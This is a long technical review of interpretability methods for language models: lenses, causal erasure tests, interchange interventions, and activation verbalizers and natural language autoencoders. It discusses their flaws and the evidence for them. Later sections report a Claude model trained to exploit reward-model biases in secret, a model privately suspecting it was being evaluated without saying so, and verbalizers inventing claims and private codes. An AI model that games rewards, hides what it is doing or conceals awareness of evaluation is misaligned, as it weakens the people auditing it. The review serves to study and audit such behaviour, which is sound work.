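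But the GPT-2 test measures how well a lens predicts the model's output, and Gurnee and colleagues had also found that the Jacobian lens was worse at this than the logit lens. The result shows that the Jacobian lens is a poor substitute for the logit lens for seeing how close a layer is to the final prediction. The test did not look for intermediate concepts, so it cannot show whether the Jacobian lens finds them in GPT-2.

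The second measure is harder to dismiss because it used the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead, which seems closer to what a lens built from effects on later positions should predict. At layer 9 of the small model, the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats (natural-logarithm units) at every distance. This counts against using it as a future-token lens. However, the Jacobian lens averages over all later positions and isn't trained to give accurate probabilities, so it could rank relevant words highly and still do badly on this measure.

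Further checks showed that common words can easily distort such scores. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1 percent of the Jacobian matrix's entries to zero, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it returned only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The quality of the fit also depended on which positions went into the average. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did better.

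*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives direct evidence that agreement with the model's output is the wrong test. Wang and Reid gave Qwen 3.6 27B the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" and looked for "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. They read the activation with a Jacobian lens spanning 39 layers. A lens with that span agreed with the model's top output token only 2 percent of the time, yet its top word on the riddle was still "Italy".

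Jacobians from different prompts differ more as the number of layers between the activation and the target grows. Averaging them cancels most of their effects but leaves a few directions that work the same way in every prompt. Wang and Reid therefore accept a readout only if it ranks the expected word well above chance and if changing the activation along that word's direction affects the model's behavior.

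Wang and Reid also found cases where the Jacobian lens misses content entirely. Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, passes text through the same 48 layers four times. A lens from the first three passes to the final output returned punctuation, but when they fitted lenses to the end of each pass instead, "Italy" was readable from the second pass onwards. The model represented "Italy" on both sides of the boundary between passes, but the averaged derivative could not carry it across.

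In Huginn, each lens worked only within about two passes of its target. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, lenses with targets spread across the model decoded "Tokyo" from the second or third pass onwards. So Lu and colleagues' failure to find intermediate results is only weak evidence that Huginn doesn't compute them, although the two experiments used different tasks.

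The distance to the target can also create false trends. With only a few targets, content seemed to build up gradually over Huginn's passes. When every pass had its own target, the amount of content stayed roughly level through the middle of the model and rose sharply only at the coda. Anyone comparing layers with a Jacobian lens should check whether the pattern persists when every layer is the same distance from its target.

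## Testing whether the model uses what the decoder reads

The checks so far vary the decoder, its labels or the network it reads, and then compare scores. Transplants do change an activation, but in an unrelated prompt, so they show what the later layers can do with it, which may differ from what they did with it in the original text.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, an ordinary language model with one added neuron that has no outgoing connections. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A linear decoder can read gender from this neuron perfectly, with high selectivity and a short codelength, but the model's output would be exactly the same without the neuron.

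To find out whether a model uses some content, an experimenter has to change the activation during the model's normal run and watch the output. One way is to erase the content. For a direction v of length one, mean ablation replaces the activation's component along v with its average m over a dataset:

erased activation = h + (m − h·v)v

Another test is to replace the component with the one from a different input. If the model uses the content, its output should change to fit the new input.

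### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues used erasure to test whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They define the influence of a direction v on any function f that turns activations into distributions:

influence of v on f = average of D(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

Their method, causal basis extraction, has four steps:

1. Search for the direction with the most influence on the lens.
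2. Search for the most influential direction at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
3. Erase each direction from the model's activations at the same layer, at every position, and let the later layers run.
4. Compare each direction's influence on the lens with its influence on the model's final output.

At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and little on the model. The model was sensitive to more directions than the lens was, and erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

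A lens that relied on something like the inert gender neuron would have failed this test. But the correlation may overstate how closely the lens and the model agree. Directions along which activations vary a lot tend to influence any function, so even unrelated functions would show some agreement. Comparing directions of similar variance would address this. Layer 18 is also late in the model, where the residual stream carries much of the activation straight to the output, so the lens and the model already have a lot in common.

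A more basic limit is that the method tests which directions a lens depends on, not the content it returns. The nonlinear lens that computes the exclusive-or of two bits in the activation can pass even if the model has not computed the exclusive-or at the layer under study. Erasing either bit's direction changes the lens's output. If the model's later layers also compute the exclusive-or, the erasure changes the model's output too, so the direction's influence on the lens agrees with its influence on the model.

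### Stimulus-response alignment

Two functions can depend on the same direction in opposite ways. Erasing it might make "dog" more likely in the lens and less likely in the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore also compared how the two outputs change. The stimulus is the change in the lens's log-probabilities after an intervention, and the response is the change in the model's:

alignment = weighted correlation of stimulus and response over all tokens

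The weights are the model's original probabilities, so low-probability tokens have little effect. An alignment of 1 means the two sets of changes are proportional, and 0 means they are unrelated.

To intervene, they replaced the activation's component in the subspace spanned by the ten most influential directions for each lens with the same component from a randomly chosen text. This keeps the activation closer to what the model normally encounters than setting the component to zero would. They changed one position at a time.

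In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. However, each lens had its own ten directions, so the two lenses were compared under different interventions.

High alignment makes it less likely that a lens succeeds through a correlation the model ignores. But a lens that does the later layers' computation itself can also have high alignment. A decoder that copied those layers perfectly would have an alignment of 1, and training a lens to match the model's output pushes it towards copying them. The exclusive-or lens would also pass this test.

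### Interventions with three lenses

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the direction a lens assigns to a word is the one the model uses for that word's concept. In the tuned lens, a word's direction is its row of the matrix U·Aₗ. In the Jacobian lens, it is the word's row of U·Jₗ, where Jₗ is the average derivative of the later layers. The tuned lens's constant cₗ does not affect a word's direction, because it adds the same amount for every input.

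Gurnee and colleagues chose prompts where they knew the intermediate concept, such as "Mars" in a question about a planet's color. They erased each lens's direction for that concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. In a second test, they exchanged the activation's amounts along two concepts' directions and left everything else unchanged. With V as the matrix whose two columns are those directions, and V⁺ as its pseudoinverse,

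amounts c = V⁺h

swapped activation = h + V(c with its entries exchanged − c)

The swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the one implied by the new concept.

On multi-step facts, erasing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as erasing those of the logit or tuned lens. In Claude models of three sizes, swaps along the Jacobian directions also succeeded substantially more often.

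The erasure result follows partly from the method, since the Jacobian lens picks directions by their average effect on the output. The swap is a harder test because replacing "Mars" with "Neptune" must make the model answer with Neptune's color, not just make the word "Neptune" more likely. The paper also describes the erasures inconsistently, placing them at the readout position in the text but at all positions in a caption. Anyone repeating the experiment should report results for both.

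Another of their experiments shows that the share of variance a component holds is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. They asked the model to talk about a concept, took the activation just before its answer, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a combination of 16 Jacobian directions and a remainder. The combination held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When the model had to think of an item from a category and name it, swapping one item for another along the combination put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for changes of the same size along the remainder.

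These results are compatible with the 0.89 correlation for the tuned lens because the two experiments tested different claims. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most influenced the lens, regardless of their meaning. Gurnee and colleagues started from a word and tested the direction the lens assigned to it. A tuned lens can depend on directions that the model uses and still give them misleading labels. Its direction for "Mars" is the one that best predicts "Mars" as the next word, but the model may use a different direction for Mars when it uses the planet only to work out a color.

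Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens somewhat better than the logit lens on ordinary text, and neither experiment contradicts that. Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens better than both at locating intermediate concepts. Barez and colleagues write that the logit and tuned lenses have hardly any use for interventions, but that seems too strong because erasing those lenses' directions still had about half the effect.

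### Interchange interventions

These experiments intervened on single directions. A nonlinear decoder may read content that no single direction holds, so testing whether the model uses that content requires another way to change it. Researchers use an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They apply φ to an activation h, change the coordinates of φ(h) that serve as the readout, and convert the result back into an activation with the inverse φ⁻¹.

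The aim is usually to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Take an algorithm for two-digit addition with a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the sum is 91, and for 18 + 11 the carry is 0. If someone runs the algorithm on 27 + 64 but copies in the carry from 18 + 11, it returns 81. An interchange intervention does the same to the network:

new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁) with the carry coordinates of φ(h₂))

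where h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two sums. The network should now also output 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Experimenters train φ to make these outputs match and then measure the accuracy on fresh examples.

This test is based on causal abstraction, which counts a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Because φ is a trained function, it can contribute content just as a decoder can. The test therefore may not fully answer the main objection to probing, even though it requires the network's behavior to change in the right way.

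### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on φ, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
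- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The match holds for the interventions experimenters normally use, in which the replacement values come from running the network and the algorithm on real inputs.

The assumptions are mild for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second assumption for standard transformers, and Sutter and colleagues proved it for transformers before training. The third can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

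Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can be an enormous lookup table. After a swap, the coordinates can identify both the original input and the variable's new value. The inverse map looks up the algorithm's output for that combination and produces an activation that makes the network return it. The lookup therefore replaces the algorithm's computation, and the later layers only convert the activation into an output.

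A table like this might be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. In their first task, a three-layer perceptron had to decide whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so these maps gave no evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. The most complex map also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights.

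The second task used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names reappear in the same order or in reverse. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training, yet the map could still match the algorithm to them.

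The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step, even before training began. A random-model baseline would therefore have shown that this map's accuracy did not depend on the model having learned the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

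Testing on new names also exposed the problem. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with names seen in training, but accuracy was low when the training and test sets shared no names. This test uses the same idea as splitting a probe's data by word type and has the same limit, since a map that learned a general rule could still pass.

### Choosing which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case how complex φ may be. Someone with good reason to think that a model stores a feature linearly can restrict φ to linear maps. Otherwise they recommend examining how accuracy changes with the map's complexity, though they acknowledge that there is no principled rule for trading one against the other. They see this as a return of the old argument about how strong a probe should be. In the names task they lean toward linear maps, because the linear score followed the model's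 own performance more closely, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction while accepting that whether a system implements a computation depends on which maps one allows. They argue that this choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation, and that generalization and prediction are the most useful considerations in making it. On this view, a map that fails on new names is a bad explanation even if it fits all the old ones.

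They also wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model that nonlinearly represents a variable with a causal role. This somewhat supports using linear maps by default. However, they note that the relevant research on language models assumes linear structure, so it would probably miss nonlinear cases. Such cases exist in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction stores a symbol and its length stores the symbol's position.

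A perfect interchange score means that two systems agree under corresponding interventions, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement may not establish where the network represents each variable.

### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Restricting φ to linear maps prevents it from being a lookup table, but *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a model has one direction, d, that records the subject's gender and another, s, that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Gender has no effect on English verbs, so the model never connects the two. But an experimenter can train a map that reads and writes along the diagonal between them:

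u = (d + s)/√2

Let the gender value be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let both subjects have the same value along s. Their activations then differ by √2 along u. Copying the value along u from "woman" to "man" adds √2·u to the activation, which equals d + s. The difference in gender has therefore moved the activation one unit towards a plural verb. If one unit is enough to change the verb, the result will look like evidence that the model has a rule by which feminine subjects take plural verbs.

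Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever a model has one direction that separates the inputs cleanly enough and another that controls the output. In Pythia 1B, they trained a map that made gender control verb number. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions, so it was barely more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use.

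With the same kind of map, the researchers found the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which they had failed to find with rotations alone. This case is more worrying because the carry is a plausible part of how a model adds. To see what the map had found, they moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed, by ten, only when activations moved along the other diagonal. For real subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs also controlled the output.

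When they then erased the plane, accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while erasing random planes left it at 99.1. The map could control the answer through this plane, but the model barely needed the plane to add. This is strong evidence against this particular carry feature, but the model may compute a carry somewhere else, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

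### Refitting the decoder after an erasure

Erasing a probe's direction can leave the content in the activations, so a small drop in performance doesn't show that the model didn't need the content, though experimenters often conclude this. Jiang demonstrated the problem in 2026 by training new probes on the erased activations. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the erasure. In Mamba, a recurrent model, tracking whether a string had an odd number of ones, probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

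For example, suppose a model stores a bit y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. The model's performance stays the same if it uses the second copy, even though it needs y, but drops sharply if it uses the first, even though y is still in the activation. Neither result shows whether the model could do the task without y.

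The bracket-tracking transformer is an example of the second case. Erasing one direction reduced its task accuracy by close to a third, but the refitted probe was as accurate as before.

Jiang instead erases a direction, refits the probe, erases the new direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. The next step is to remove all these directions from the model as it runs and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random subspace of the same size. On the odd-or-even task, fine-tuned versions of Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy above guessing, respectively. Removing random subspaces reduced it by 2.4 and 1.3 percent. Erasing single directions had made the same content look almost irrelevant.

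These figures are very uncertain. The result for Pythia has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across four training runs. In 12 of 16 cases with the pretrained models, probes still performed above chance after the procedure had removed its limit of 256 directions, so some content usually remained. Raising the limit could remove more content, but removing a large part of a layer does damage regardless of what that part contains. Removing 256 random directions eliminated 42 percent of Pythia's above-chance accuracy on bracket tracking.

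The same concern applies to the lens experiments. Causal basis extraction erases one direction at a time from the model, so a small effect may only mean that the model holds another copy of the content. Someone who erases the Jacobian lens direction for "Mars" should check whether a newly trained decoder can still recover Mars.

For a nonlinear lens, the refitted decoder has to be nonlinear too, because a perceptron and the model's own layers may still be able to use content that no linear probe can find. In one small Mamba model, Jiang removed 23 directions, which left a linear probe scoring 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, but the model still solved the odd-or-even task as well as before. Using a nonlinear decoder doesn't fully solve the problem. Jiang cites earlier work in which researchers erased a concept so that one kind of nonlinear decoder could not recover it, but another kind still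 could.

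## Decoders that answer in sentences

The decoder with the greatest capacity is another language model. This kind of decoder, called an activation verbalizer, takes an activation from the model under study, the target, and writes a description of it or answers a question about it. It can express things that a list of single words can't, such as that the target has computed an answer different from the one a tool returned. But its billions of pretrained weights already encode many facts and patterns of which sentences go together, so it can write a convincing description even when it gets very little information from the activation.

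Patchscopes is a verbalizer that needs no training. It transplants an activation into a second prompt. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, using texts for which the experimenter already knows the answers. LIT reads the activations at every position in a layer, whereas Patchscopes reads one. Anthropic has applied a related type of verbalizer, the activation oracle, to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

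### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the target's internal state but not by prompting the target. They tested LIT and Patchscopes on six kinds of fact that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The activation-free baseline was the same model with no activations, given the target's input text and the question. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers 1 to 15:

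| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 31 | 82 |
| Food from a country | 45 | 21 | 58 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 41 | 59 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 73 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 32 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 28 | 43 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 |

With Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 68 percent, compared with 61 percent for LIT and 27 percent for Patchscopes. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

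LIT scored significantly higher than the baseline on the two athlete tasks with Llama. The difference could come from privileged information, but the baseline was not trained to give short answers and may sometimes have reached its 20-token limit.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With activations from all positions, this method averaged 64 percent, compared with 61 for LIT at the same layer. With a single activation, it averaged about 31 percent using the better of two reconstruction models, while Patchscopes with one source layer and one target layer averaged about 10. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment doesn't show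 that verbalizers work this way.

### Tests with invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of fictional people. Each person had six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favorite sport. In the first version of the dataset, the attributes fit stereotypes associated with the person's name. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used made-up names and attributes.

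LIT scored 72 percent on country of origin in the first version and 3 percent in the shuffled one. The text-only baseline had no information about these people but scored 36 percent in the first version, because a name often suggests a country. When the verbalizer received activations from the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the answers came from the verbalizer's own associations.

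Patchscopes still scored 24 percent on favorite sport and 27 percent on favorite board game in the shuffled version. Some of those answers may be correct by chance, because Patchscopes again has one attempt per layer and there are few popular sports.

In the version with made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six questions. This result is harder to interpret than the shuffled one because the target had learned the facts but may not have retrieved them in the layers that the experimenters read. If so, even a perfect verbalizer could not have decoded them from those layers.

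A follow-up used 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and the verbalizer also learned the facts. Average accuracy over the six attributes was 24 percent for LIT and 25 percent for a linear probe on the target's activations. Guessing would be right at least 10 percent of the time, so the activations probably held some of the facts, but not in a form that either decoder could read well.

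Li and colleagues then swapped the roles and used an ordinary Llama that had never learned about the invented people as the target. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should now score zero, which is too strict because a verbalizer that has learned the ten possible answers will sometimes guess correctly. But the verbalizers gave the correct answers about as often as when the target had learned the facts. LIT averaged 27 percent, compared with 24 before, and Patchscopes averaged 37 percent, compared with 35.

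### Natural language autoencoders

Verbalizers like LIT can only train on questions whose answers the experimenter knows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), removes this limit by adding a second model. A verbalizer, AV, writes a text z about an activation h. A reconstructor, AR, sees only the text and has to recover the activation:

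loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², with z sampled from AV(h)

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so always returning the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The verbalizer is a copy of the target that receives h in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one under study, followed by an affine map. Training has two stages:

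1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads truncated texts and writes down which features a language model would use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This warm start gives a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it was after the warm start.

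The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while their scores rose. Much of the readability therefore comes from the warm start. The drawback is that Opus saw only the input text and had to imagine what a model would be doing with it. When a description talks about what the target "expects" next, that wording comes from Opus.

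A pair could also score well by copying the input into the description, or by using words in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some copying, but a description has fewer than 500 tokens, too few to hold a long context. They tested for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the pair wasn't relying on exact wording or order.

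### What reconstruction rewards

By Anthropic's criterion, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this tests only whether the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. "The third house on the left" is enough to find a house but doesn't describe it. Similarly, a text can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does in the model.

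The mathematics supports them. Let μ be the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes a particular text. In the released autoencoders, activations and reconstructions both have length one, so the squared error of a reconstruction u is 2 − 2h·u, and its average is 2 − 2μ·u. The best u points in the direction of μ, which gives

lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

This derivation comes from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The error depends only on which activations share a text, not on what the text means. If a verbalizer always wrote "king" for activations about queens, a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to map "king" to those activations, and the loss would be just as low.

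*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims in the descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the score for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed 1,517 claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only 2.1 percent of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse (1.6 to 4.2 percent, depending on the threshold).

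This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control using a topic the activation was known to encode, the test detected the dependence only 28 percent of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be closer to 8 percent. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction while paraphrasing did not, so the high score seems to come from the gist.

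Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. All five standard runs developed private codes, meaning false claims that the reconstructor relied on. When a separately trained reconstructor was given the same texts, the share of these claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

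The earlier tests with paraphrases and translations would not detect this kind of code. A French translation of "king" still means king, and the original reconstructor can still treat it as "queen". The test results rule out codes based on wording or order, but not codes made of false claims.

### Unsupported claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizers produce false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean history, for instance, one verbalizer's output named a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims were more often correct when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighboring positions rather than appearing once. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual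 claims.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the problem grew. A judge model split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. By the end of training, the text contradicted or failed to support 78 to 84 percent of the claims. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the figure was 76 to 93 percent. One verbalizer produced three other names from a sentence saying that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell.

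The main result is that variance explained correlates with an index of confabulation, at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the index averages unsupported claims with writing defects, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a training run will be highly correlated. The increase in the share of unsupported claims, at most about 11 percentage points, is more informative.

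The descriptions also became more useful for telling similar texts apart. Lek and colleagues built pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answered a question about one text using either that text's description or its twin's. The correct answer's log-probability was higher with the text's own description, by 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start and by 1.2 to 2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. So the verbalizer was using information from the particular activation, even though it also invented details.

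The judge counts a claim as unsupported when the source text neither states nor implies it. It could therefore count a correct report of a word that the target is planning to write as a confabulation, even though people want verbalizers to find such plans. Because the figures measure disagreement with the text, they will somewhat overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation.

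### Training that reduces false claims

In Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the description doesn't reduce the ordinary loss. If the noisy copy suggests either right or up, "horizontal" shows that the answer is right, so the description reduces the new loss.

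| Target | Unsupported claims, ordinary training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, ordinary training | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Classification accuracy is how often a judge could identify properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, from the description. Flow-NLA kept that accuracy and made fewer unsupported claims, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Its loss doesn't check claims against anything either, so private codes remain possible.

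A more direct approach is to use a judge that rewards verifiably true claims and penalizes verifiably false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this for the last 50 training iterations in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Accuracy improved substantially, but the verbalizers became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the target. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only verify claims against the context, so it doesn't directly reward correct claims about anything the target has computed but not written.

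In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the verbalizer into two models. The first reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate frozen model answers questions from that reconstruction. Errors are easier to trace this way because anyone can read the reconstruction. They then trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers.

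With Llama 3.1 8B decoding its own activations, this raised the score for gist from 0.42 to 0.59 and for details from 0.50 to 0.62. The best earlier verbalizer had scored 0.45 and 0.53. But the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.6 to 28 percent, and the model that judged the final answers had also supplied the training rewards. On clinical summaries from outside the training data, scored by a different judge, the method produced invented patient names far less often than verbalizers trained on questions. These results all measure recovery of the input, so they show that the method makes verbalizers more accurate but don't show that verbalizers read privileged information.

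Dingeto instead trains the target model alongside linear decoders that keep chosen facts readable from its activations. A newly trained probe can then check what a verbalizer writes about those facts. On Pythia 160M, such a probe scored 0.96 at separating the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. Guessing would score 0.5. The method only works if researchers choose the facts in advance and can retrain the model they want to study.

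### Findings that other methods confirmed

Despite these error rates, natural language autoencoders have led researchers to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is the most convincing of their cases because the faulty data exist whether or not the verbalizer was right.

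In another, the experimenters rigged a calculator to return 492, but the model still gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features contribute to an output, also showed an early feature for numbers ending in 91 that outweighed the tool's result.

They also used the reconstructor to intervene. When the model was going to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new line switched to the mouse rhyme about half the time. Since the edit contained "mouse", it may simply have made that word more likely.

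A second edit avoids this problem. The model had read that even numbers earn a reward, and it gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description made it give more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that the added vector could work like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the test shows that the reconstructor can produce a vector the model responds to, but not whether the verbalizer described the original activation correctly.

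The same dispute arises over whether models recognize tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the decoded descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated in more than 5 percent of transcripts, compared with 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never said so. The rate of such descriptions rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the rate would change in the same way if the activations represented only that a prompt sounds artificial. The measurements do track something about evaluations, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

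Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave autoencoders to AI agents that were auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had been trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those biases in secret. Agents with an autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

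But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained the invented research. Li and colleagues similarly found verbalizers reporting facts that only the verbalizers had learned. Autoencoders trained at a later layer started from the same weights but mentioned individual biases and not reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered too. Information leaked from a copy's weights is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it can't show that the model was using that knowledge at the position the auditor read.

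### Longer training and auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing built evaluations that are closer to what auditors need. In one group, Qwen3-8B had to identify a blog author's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. It answered either from the document or from descriptions of its own activations at a few random positions. Accuracy was higher with the descriptions than with the document for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

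This is the best evidence so far that a verbalizer can beat the text-only baseline. The properties can be inferred from the text, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, but Qwen apparently represents them better than it can report them. Another possible explanation is the usual warm start, which trains the verbalizer to comment on genre and style by imitating a stronger model and might help it answer such questions. A fair control would give Qwen the same training on texts and then have it describe the documents directly.

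Another evaluation concerns the model's behavior. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, the researchers removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then used a description of the activation at that mark to decide whether the mark had influenced Qwen. The text doesn't reveal whether it had, so this is a better test of privileged information than naming currencies.

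Scores on every evaluation improved during the first 100 training iterations. After that, the average trends over 12 runs of 500 iterations differed by evaluation. Descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of training. Scores for hint influence and author age stopped improving. Scores for historical period and for naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer declined while reconstruction continued to improve.

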